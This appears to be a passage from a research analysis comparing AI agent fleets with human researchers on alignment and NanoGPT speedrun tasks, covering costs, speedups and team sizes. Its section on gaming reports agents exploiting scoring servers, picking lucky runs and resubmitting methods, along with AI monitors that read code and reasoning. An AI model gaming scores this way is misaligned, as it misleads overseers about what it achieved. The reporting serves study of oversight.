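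Suppose, for illustration, that people would have needed the same 800 hours. Two people would take ten working weeks, so the agents' five days would be a 14-fold speedup. Nine people would take a little over two weeks, so the speedup would be about threefold. On this assumption, the threefold speedup comes from the agents working through nights and weekends, and the rest of the 14-fold speedup comes from comparing nine agents with two people.

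Costs are easier to compare. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour in the follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. At that rate, the 112 human hours would cost $16,800, which is close to the agents' whole bill, including their training runs. The agents therefore got much further for about the same money. In METR's terms, their expenditure horizon on this problem was probably above $17,000, although the comparison favors them because they had the humans' work to build on. The problem also had a lot of room for improvement, whereas one that people had competed on for years, such as NanoGPT's training speed, would have less.

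Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This is doubtful for their own problem because the training runs are long. The nine agents worked about 89 hours each, long enough for dozens of experiments, each informed by the ones before. If 300 agents shared the same total of 800 hours, each would have two hours and forty minutes, enough for one or two of the longest runs. With 800 agents, none would have time to finish one. A larger fleet could still reach 0.97 in less than five days, but it would have to rely much less on learning from one experiment to the next and more on a wider range of first guesses.

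### Starting directions and idea collapse

The agents did not produce a wide range of guesses by themselves. In the main experiment, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or changing how much weight each training example gets. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents with no assigned directions. That team improved more slowly and finished lower, but still reached almost three times the human baseline.

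To measure how varied the ideas were, the researchers had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data, combining several models, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family i. If nine agents all work in one family, H is 0. If they divide evenly among three families, it is 1.6 bits, and if each has a family to itself, it is 3.2 bits. In the undirected team, entropy fell quickly as the agents crowded into a few families, especially self-training. This is idea collapse, measured directly. The assigned directions prevented it.

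Three hundred undirected copies would probably work on the same few families of ideas. Some of that work would still be useful, since a family has room for many variants, but extra agents would mostly test variants of ideas that others were already testing. Spreading the agents evenly over eleven families would still put about 27 in each. Someone would have to write the fleet a much longer list of directions.

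Claude did not write a good set of hints itself. When the researchers had it generate a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and the agents made much less progress. Extra rounds of sampling and debate helped somewhat. Many of the ideas also sounded sensible but did not work, and agents committed to them in advance kept using computing power on them after bad early results, when they would otherwise have moved on. So the 0.97 depended partly on nine short hints from people who knew the field.

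The comparison rests on one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the difference. Wen and colleagues also report two lessons from developing the system, which they call preliminary. Agents did worse when people made them follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick test before committing to a full experiment. Agents shared findings best when each sandbox held a complete local copy of all the findings. Those that had to search a database tended to try a few keywords, and missed results they would not have thought to look for.

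### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A method has limited value if it only helps one student learn from one teacher on one kind of data. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods for judging chat responses on two new tasks, checking maths answers and checking code. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove parts.

According to Anthropic, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was about twice the human baseline for code. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained judgements, which are much poorer for code than for maths.

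The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, using the company's own training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes this as the winning method failing in production, and Anthropic's announcement also calls it the agents' most effective method. But the full account by Wen and colleagues shows that this method had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the method that scored 0.97 was not tested at that scale. The researchers suspect they elicited the large model's preferences poorly, because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two responses.

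One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that the discoveries are useless for large models. Still, Wen and colleagues conclude that their agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. This is a problem for a small institute, which is largely confined to small models, and running more agents on the same two Qwen models would not solve it.

### Ten more problems

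In the follow-up, which Anthropic published in August 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to counter ten alignment failures. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests). The agents worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first surveyed the published research for the agents that would work on the failures. Five agents then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. The largest group on any single problem was twelve agents, in a later test on bigger models, which is still far fewer than a few hundred.

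An agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, then wrote a short paper describing a new method. After an automated review of the code, it trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

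Training that raises a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. They also threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, a better result than in April. However, the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

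Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. One team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and closed 71% of the gap on it. Of two related benchmarks that it had not optimised, the team closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three teams of eight agents then each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and almost none of their gains carried over either. If 300 agents optimised a single benchmark, they could make very fast progress on it without making progress on anything else.

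The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. All ten failures scored lower on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed because the test was small and could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. The participants had up to eight hours to write each proposal and could not test it. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The table lists the best proposal that passed the check on general abilities and how long the five agents took to beat the human proposals.

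| Failure | Gap closed by agents | Gap closed by best human proposal | Hours until agents were ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 51% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0% | 0.0 |

The only human proposal for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but failed the check, so it counts as zero. The agents took 3.5 hours to pass 23%.

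Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' figure counts only the best of more than 150 methods in each run, averaged over several runs. The best human proposal closed 51%, so the agents still clearly did better, but by a much smaller margin. Another human proposal closed 68% but failed the check on general abilities.

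Even the comparison with the best proposal is uneven, because people submitted a plan without seeing any results, while the agents could run a method, read the score and try again. Picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' figure. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest, and suggest using agents to find promising methods for people to refine.

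The hours in the table arguably favour the people more than the percentages do. On deception, five agents with a GPU each needed almost ten hours of trial and error to beat a plan that a person had written in a day without running anything. But the agents were cheap. The average wait of 6.4 hours, or 32 agent-hours, comes to about $130 at Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 per agent-hour, compared with up to $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The $4 covers only inference, which is one reason it is so far below April's $22, which includes the training runs.

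None of these results measure a research speedup. Measuring one would require giving a human team the same GPUs and freedom to iterate, and recording when it reached 82%.

### Assigned directions stopped helping

The follow-up also used more runs to test April's finding about starting directions. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of five-agent team on jailbreaks, running each kind seven times. One kind had no human ideas, one had a single human idea shared by all five agents, and one had a different human idea for each agent.

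The three kinds of team did about equally well, with the teams without human ideas slightly ahead. Giving the agents five different ideas made the search more varied at the start (1.9 bits of entropy, against 1.5 for a shared idea), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were down to around 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3 for the eight families of method, which means that nearly all of the agents' recent proposals belonged to one family.

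This weakens April's conclusion, because seven runs of each kind are better evidence than one. But the set-ups differed. In April, people gave the agents vague hints. In the follow-up, each agent received a complete proposal but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better, and a leaderboard made it obvious what was working. The follow-up also used a newer model. A reasonable reading of both experiments is that different starting points help only as long as something keeps the agents from converging on the same approach.

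Convergence is sometimes reasonable. On two of the ten failures, agents began with ordinary training on example answers and switched to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, when that scored higher. Good human researchers would do the same. Convergence is harmful when every agent moves to the best-known approach and a better one goes untried. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this on sycophancy. When an AI judge rejected proposals it didn't find surprising enough, the best method closed 34% of the gap instead of 23%. The same filter made no difference to the score on power seeking. In a separate behavioural audit, the new sycophancy method did worse than the old one, so the filter had not clearly produced a better method.

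The value of sharing results is just as uncertain. A team working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap with the forum and leaderboard and 17% without them. The comparison used one run of each, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than six percentage points.

### What more agent-hours bought

The longest runs show how quickly a group of agents can exhaust the improvements it is able to find. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents work for seven days on a 32-billion-parameter model and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model, with eight GPUs per agent. The goal was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, as scored by Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke the behaviour and a judge model rates the replies. The table gives the best valid score so far, on a scale that rewards improving all ten.

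| Time | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

On the smaller model, the agents raised their first-day score by about a quarter over the last six days. On the larger one, they found their best method with 80 hours left, then submitted 112 more over up to 960 agent-hours without beating it. Since more time did not help these twelve agents improve that result, another twelve copies probably would not have improved it either, unless they had different ideas.

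One submission for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48, more than twice the winner's score, but the rules excluded it because the resulting model refused too many harmless requests. Every other submission that scored above the winner failed for the same reason. The agents knew how to make a model safer by making it refuse more, but in seven days they did not find a way to get the same safety without the added refusals.

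The shorter runs on the ten failures were similar, with agents reaching on average about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Some of the later gains may also have improved only the score. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues took four methods each from different points in the ranking and tested them with Petri, which the agents had not optimised for in these runs. On prompt injection, the top-ranked method brought an improvement of 6.6 points and the middle-ranked method 6.2. On deception, the top-ranked method was no better than the middle-ranked one. This sample is too small to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a fleet could spend most of its hours on improvements that hardly matter outside the benchmark.

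### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The April attempt to transfer a method to a commercial model had failed. In the follow-up, Anthropic ran the search on such a model from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of the company's alignment training. To limit the resources each attempt used, Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not invent new training methods.

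The automated researcher tested more than 50 datasets in around 60 hours. The best one, which used about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues refer to a single automated researcher and don't say how many agents it comprised, so the agent-hours are unknown.

This is the most impressive result in either study because it concerns a model that people use. But it is easy to overstate, because Sonnet 5 was optimising the same Petri audit that produced the 65%, while Anthropic's production training had to prepare the model for far more than ten failures. Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that ratio compares amounts of training data. We don't know how long Anthropic's staff took to reach 72%, so again we can't calculate a speedup.

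An outside institute would struggle to repeat the experiment, however many agents it had, because it would need a partly trained leading model and enough chips to train it 50 times. With open models, it could do something closer to the twelve-agent runs, which used 96 GPUs for training alone.

### Agents that gamed the score

In both studies, some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. In April, agents exploited accidental patterns in the data, picked out lucky training runs, and used the scoring server to learn correct answers. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game but had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. Even without such tricks, an agent that can submit as often as it likes will gradually fit its method to the test examples, so the 0.94 on maths is more convincing evidence than the 0.97.

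Limiting the number of submissions did little to stop the gaming, because the agents rationed them. The gaming stopped only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. A limit that strict would deprive a large fleet of the quick feedback that makes it useful.

The follow-up had much stronger safeguards. One AI monitor read every method's code before training, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. After the runs, a third monitor read the full transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious one. It confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result.

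That count includes only attempts the monitor could detect. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

Checking a bigger fleet's work would be a large job. The agents in the follow-up produced about 1,600 methods in at most 2,400 agent-hours. At the same rate, 300 agents would produce about 4,800 methods a day, of which about 115 would involve attempted cheating. People could not read them all, so they would have to rely on automated monitors for most of the checking, inspect the leading methods themselves, and retest those on data that no agent had been able to score against.

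These checks all depend on a trustworthy test. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it is unusually easy to score, and the ten failures all had benchmarks or an automated audit. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research consists of tasks that are hard for people to supervise, and that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without intending to deceive. On such tasks, the time people need to judge the work may limit a fleet's progress long before the number of agents does.

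## Agents against human experts on the NanoGPT speedrun

Anthropic's agents beat the work of people who had spent at most a week on their problems. The NanoGPT speedrun, which Trammell suggests for testing groups of agents, is much harder to win because dozens of people have spent more than two years making the same training program faster.

### The contest and its records

Contestants race to train a small language model, originally the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on eight H100 GPUs until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not trained on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The rules fix the hardware and the target, but contestants may change the model's design, the low-level GPU code, and the optimizer, which is the procedure that uses the model's errors to adjust its parameters. Each record builds on the code of the one before.

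A run took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. By March 2026 it took 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup that METR (2026) traced through 77 records by 36 contributors. Most of the speedup came from known techniques. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it a further 3.0 times faster, and invented ideas a further 1.6 times. Inventions became more common as contributors used up the ready-made techniques. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That early invention was the optimizer Muon, which developers have since used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two much larger language models. Most speedrun techniques have not been adopted in this way, and some probably work only on small models.

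Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. Companies had built all four agents specifically for this kind of research. One of them, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but many recent human records were no deeper. The records don't include failed attempts or the computing power used, so an institute can't use them to judge whether its money would be better spent on agents or on people.

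### What people pay for 1%

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which human improvement overtakes an agent's. Both start from the same record, and the agent's spending includes the cost of its experiments. When improvement is plotted against spending, the agent's curve typically rises steeply and then flattens, while the human curve keeps climbing.

To draw the human curve for its July 2026 study, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records to date. They remembered spending a total of 142 hours on six of those records. The six improvements added up to 9.8%, so each 1% had taken about 14 hours. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. It estimated 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records were more than a third below the contributors' figures. Scaling its estimates up to match gave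 about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

Both figures rest on two people's memories and are probably too low. One of the two contributors spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Divided among that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average from the interviews. Computing costs make much less difference. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each of the two spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records and mostly worked with one GPU at a time.

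As training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, people needed about the same number of hours for each further 1% improvement. In the growth equation that uses λ and β, this puts β near zero, which means that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. But it helps to interpret the agents' results, because if an agent stalls while people still need the same number of hours for each 1%, there are improvements left that the agent can't find.

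### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR ran one agent on each of six models. Every agent started from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s, enough to test several ideas at once, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on inference and experiments combined. The agents could not edit the timer or the loss calculation. METR added this restriction after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task.

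Training times and losses vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will sometimes mistake a lucky run for progress. METR checked for this by rerunning each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon and a gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with a horizon of $2,300 and a gain of about 1%.

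Spending $10,000 on people at METR's rate yields an improvement of about 4%, compared with 1.5% for the same amount spent on the best agent. Up to $3,300, the agent was at least as good a purchase as people. The remaining $6,700 yielded almost no further improvement, but would have yielded another 2.7% if spent on people.

The agent was no faster in calendar time either. An expert who needs 16 hours for each 1% would gain 1.5% in three working days, whereas the agent took up to five days and nights. On these figures, the agent could be as slow as 0.6 times the speed of a single expert. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, took a large lead over two researchers in the same five days. The most obvious difference between the two cases is how much work people had already done on the problem.

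In most runs, experiments cost far more than the agent's thinking. METR attributes this to its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working. With 32 GPUs always available, the agents ran many experiments they probably didn't need. A more economical set-up would reach the same result for less money, but the horizon would hardly change, because it depends mainly on where the agent's curve flattens. An agent that gets stuck at 1.3% has a horizon of about $3,300 (1.3 times $2,500), whether it spent $500 or $3,000 to get there.

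The assumed price of human work matters much more, as METR shows by recalculating the two best horizons.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work costs little, the agents lose their lead almost immediately. If it costs $10,000 per 1% gain, Opus 4.8 stays ahead for its whole budget, and the $14,400 figure is extrapolated beyond that budget. Counting the contributors' unpaid thinking time would put the true figure between the last two rows. The agents may therefore have been worth more than the headline figures suggest, but their gains are still 1.5% and 1%, whatever human work is assumed to cost.

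### What the maintainer would have accepted

A change can shorten the training time without improving the program. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the ten main changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made between them and would have accepted seven. Without the three rejected changes, only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would remain. People could have produced the remaining speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5% for about $2,250 and $1,250.

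The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the GPUs. The agent had found the bottleneck by timing individual steps in its training logs, as a human engineer would have. Most of Opus 4.8's confirmed gain came from giving the last stage of training a larger share of the steps, so that the model reached the target about 60 steps sooner. One of the rejected changes trained until the loss first touched 3.28 and then stopped, a trick tuned too closely to this target to be useful anywhere else.

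The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. Such changes can still set a record, but they are less likely to help anyone train another model, which is the main reason an institute would care about the speedrun.

### The apple-picking model

METR's apple-picking model explains why an institute can't stay ahead of human experts just by running more copies of an agent. In the model, possible improvements are apples on a tree, and the difficult ones are higher up.

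1. An agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply. A person picks more slowly, so at first the agent is ahead.
2. The low branches empty. The agent keeps paying for its search but finds less and less, because it cannot reach any higher.
3. The person can climb, and goes on picking at about the same price. At some budget the person catches up, and that budget is the expenditure horizon.
4. A second copy of the agent has exactly the same reach. If it begins where the first one stopped, the low branches are already bare. If both begin from the same record, they pick much the same apples.

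The model implies that earlier work by agents leaves less for later agents to find, while earlier work by people does not affect how agents compare with people. Record 78 already contained some agent-made improvements, so METR expected its agents to find less there than in a program that only people had optimised. The model also suggests that an institute should pay for agents until another dollar spent on them buys no more improvement than a dollar spent on people, then switch to people. When a new AI model comes out that can find improvements earlier ones could not, the institute can use agents to collect those, then switch back to people.

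METR had already seen the agent and human curves cross in RE-Bench, its 2024 benchmark of AI research tasks, and they also cross in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark. RE-Bench's cost comparison left out the computing power used for experiments, which made up most of the cost of the speedrun. METR does not expect the pattern to last. Once an agent's returns fall no faster than a person's, the curves may never cross, and the horizon is no longer meaningful.

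### What 300 runs would add

Nobody has put 300 agents on the speedrun, and the experiments that vary the number of agents use other problems. Based on METR's figures, 300 runs at $10,000 each would cost $3 million, roughly twelve times METR's estimate of the value of all human labour on the speedrun up to April 2026.

The speedup this money buys depends on how much the runs' findings overlap. If every run finds the same improvements, 300 runs cut training time by 1.5%, the same as one run. If every run finds different improvements and they all work together, each run cuts the remaining time by 1.5%, and training time falls from 85.56 seconds to less than one second. The second case is hard to believe because the agents mostly adjust settings.

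For the cases in between, suppose that all the improvements within the agents' reach add up to R, and that each run finds a random share p of them. Then n runs together find

R × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

METR's two best runs give a crude hint about R. Each made five main changes, and only one pair looks alike. Both agents let training continue past the end of its planned schedule. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. By the same method, two sets of five changes with one in common suggest about 25 findable changes (5 × 5 / 1). At the average gain of roughly 0.25% per change, they would add up to about 6%. One match between two different models is very weak evidence, and 300 copies of one model would probably find more of the same changes.

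If R is 6% and each run finds a quarter of it, two runs together find 2.6%, ten find 5.7%, and 300 find 6.0%. The last 290 runs add 0.3 percentage points and cost $2.9 million.

The table compares these cases with human experts who work 40 hours in the same week. It applies a parallel returns exponent of 0.5 to the team of thirty and counts only labour for the human experts.

| Who works on the speedrun for five days | Cost | Reduction in training time |
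|---|---|---|
| One agent | $10,000 | 1.5% |
| 300 agents, finds overlap fully | $3 million | 1.5% |
| 300 agents, finds overlap partly | $3 million | 6% |
| 300 agents, finds never overlap | $3 million | 99% |
| One expert | $6,000 | 2.5% |
| Thirty experts | $180,000 | 13% |

Unless the overlap is very small, a modest number of agents running the models METR tested would do worse than a good human team on this problem and cost many times as much. Ten agents and a few people would be a much better use of the money.

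### Newer models

The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested many newer, better models on a different version of the contest, the optimizer track. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss, regardless of how long those steps take.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a first attempt in May. Over two weeks, agents running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 at the time. The agents were good at tuning settings and stacking known methods, but they depended heavily on ideas that people were publishing at the same time. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

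The agents also needed supervision. Staff stepped in about 100 times, often only to check on progress. In its first session, the Claude agent was idle for about 22 hours because it kept deciding that it had finished. It adopted Contra-Muon, one of its most useful methods, only because a restart led it to look at the public proposals again.

A much larger test followed in August. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs of 18 models, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record by then was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run, including these six.

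| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best performer on METR's task. It also kept improving for much longer. Half of its progress came after the first day, whereas the older models' progress on METR's task levelled off.

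The two tests measure different things, so the Fable 5 result doesn't show that the apple-picking model is out of date. METR started its agents at the frontier, where every improvement had to be new. Fable 5 started well behind the frontier and was catching up with methods that people had already found. Even without internet access, a model may have learned some of those methods from its training data. METR ran into this problem when it started agents from a record set in 2024. Opus 4.7's output included a plan to apply "known speedrun improvements", and named one. Prime Intellect found that the winning ingredients in its August runs all resembled published ones, and that no run had produced a fundamentally new method. It also doesn't estimate what the human record cost, so its result gives no expenditure horizon to compare with METR's.

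The August runs offer some evidence about fleets because Prime Intellect ran most models several times. Almost all the models found the same winning ideas. The better ones differed by repeating borderline tests before giving up on an idea, retrying old failures after the recipe had changed, and removing parts that no longer helped. When Fable 5 could find nothing more by changing one setting at a time, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. All of this takes a long series of experiments, which 300 agents working in parallel for a day cannot replace.

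The spread between runs suggests how much would be lost. Two runs of the same model typically stood about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If the results follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of 300 runs should beat the average run by about 140 steps. Fable 5's 3,010 steps after a day was already the best of about three runs, so the best of 300 might be around 2,910. The run that continued for 8.7 days reached 2,726, so one agent working for less than nine days would beat 300 agents working separately for one day, with about 3% of the agent-hours. Agents that combined their findings would do better than agents that only kept the best run, but not by much if they had mostly found the same things.

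Other evidence on newer models is less detailed. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the task with a single H100, but cautions that this does not show it can run training at the scale of a leading model. Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, in which agents given eight GPUs for about 2.7 days recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans had made in five months.

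Agents have set records on the original contest too. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, an automated research system built by the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. At METR's rate, people would have charged about $7,000 for that 2.8% reduction. Recursive explains in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that it chose the speedrun and similar benchmarks partly because they have clear metrics and scoring programs that can be protected against cheating.

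None of these tests includes a person and an agent working together. METR expects this combination to beat either alone if people choose well when to use the agent, although an earlier trial found that AI help can make people less productive. The May runs were close to such a partnership, with people supplying most of the new ideas and agents quickly testing and combining them. People's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work mostly describe this kind of use, so they can be much higher than the speedrun results without contradicting them.

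### One idea worth 178 small ones

In October 2026, the method in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the speedrun record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. It gives the model hints retrieved using n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or word fragments. Brunborg calculates that this change improved the record by more than all the other changes since 2025 combined.

Shortening training by that much would take about 178 successive improvements of 1%. At $2,500 each, they would cost about $440,000, well above METR's estimate for all the human work on the speedrun up to April. METR had warned that its measure suits problems where progress is fairly smooth, and progress on the speedrun had looked smooth until this jump. After a jump this large, the average cost of a 1% improvement is a poor guide to what the next idea will be worth.

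The jump also gives an institute reason to want a fleet that tries unusual ideas. Three hundred agents that each find a slightly different 1.5% improvement to the existing recipe are competing for a small pool of gains. If one of them tried something as unusual as Brunborg did, the result could be worth more than everything the others found, and would justify a lot of duplicated work. But the agents in METR's study used their budgets on settings and schedules, and those that Prime Intellect told to look for new ideas found none that worked.

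## Teams of one to nine agents on machine-learning experiments

The speedrun tests mostly measured one agent at a time, so they don't show what a second or a ninth agent adds. In 2026 several research groups varied the number of agents, or how the agents worked together, and held most other things fixed. When a bigger team does no better than a small one, its agents are likely trying the same ideas, spending their effort on keeping up with one another, or waiting for GPUs, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

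### Autoresearch

Several of the studies build on autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. It gives one agent a script that trains a small language model for five minutes on one H100. The agent edits the script and keeps the changes that lower the model's score in bits per byte. This score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. The unmodified script scores about 0.998. Unlike the speedrun, autoresearch fixes the training time and measures the model's quality.

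*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task to a single consumer graphics card and compared one agent with two kinds of team over 50 rounds. In the first, three agents proposed changes separately, and a coordinator tried to merge the changes that helped. In the second, three specialists took turns editing the same script before a single training run. The agents ran on GLM-4.6V, a weak model by current standards.

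With five-minute training runs, the separate agents found seven improvements and the specialists found three, while the lone agent stalled early. But the separate agents could train up to four versions of the model per round and the specialists normally trained one, so the specialists may have done better per training run. Even in this small study, agents duplicated ideas and had trouble coordinating. The separate agents spent many of their runs making the same layers of the model narrower and narrower. The specialists combined several changes at once, but their code crashed more often because each built on edits the others had just made.

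### Crews of two to fourteen

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. Its agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and usually work in a group of nine, with three analysts proposing experiments and six experimenters running them. The agents criticise proposals on a shared forum before using GPU time on them, and keep a common record of the best script and the ideas that failed. When progress stops, they regroup into new teams around different ideas.

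On the autoresearch task, the crew reached a score of 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a lone agent took 65. The lone agent later caught up, scoring 0.9773 after 83 experiments against the crew's 0.9777 after 71, a difference smaller than the random variation between training runs. The crew's advantage was clearer when both started from a script that had already been improved. The crew accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, and the lone agent accepted none in 100. One of the seven only remeasured the starting point, and each system had a single run. Still, the crew's total gain was almost seven times the usual variation between training runs, and its first real improvement came from an idea the lone agent never proposed.

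Gao and colleagues then varied the team size on three tasks. The drug task is to predict which molecules block an ion channel in the heart, and the protein task is to predict how mutations change the way the coronavirus spike protein binds to human cells.

| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug task (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Protein task (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
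| Autoresearch (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest team was never the best, and on the protein task it did worse than a single agent, which scored 0.593. Some of the differences may be due to chance. On the drug task, three runs with nine agents scored from 0.830 to 0.867, so nine agents may be no better than fourteen. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline on the protein task, where three runs with nine agents all scored between 0.63 and 0.69.

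These tests limited the compute available for experiments, so a larger team could not run more experiments. Extra agents mainly added proposals and discussion. The results therefore show whether a larger team chooses better experiments, and on autoresearch nine agents chose no better than two.

### Duplicated ideas

Gao and colleagues also ran six agents that could not see one another's work. Within their first two experiments, five of them found the same first improvement, halving the amount of text the model processes in each training step. About a third of the 50 experiments were duplicates like this. The agents later explored different directions, but none could combine its discoveries with the others'. Their best score was 0.9833, clearly worse than the crew's 0.9777.

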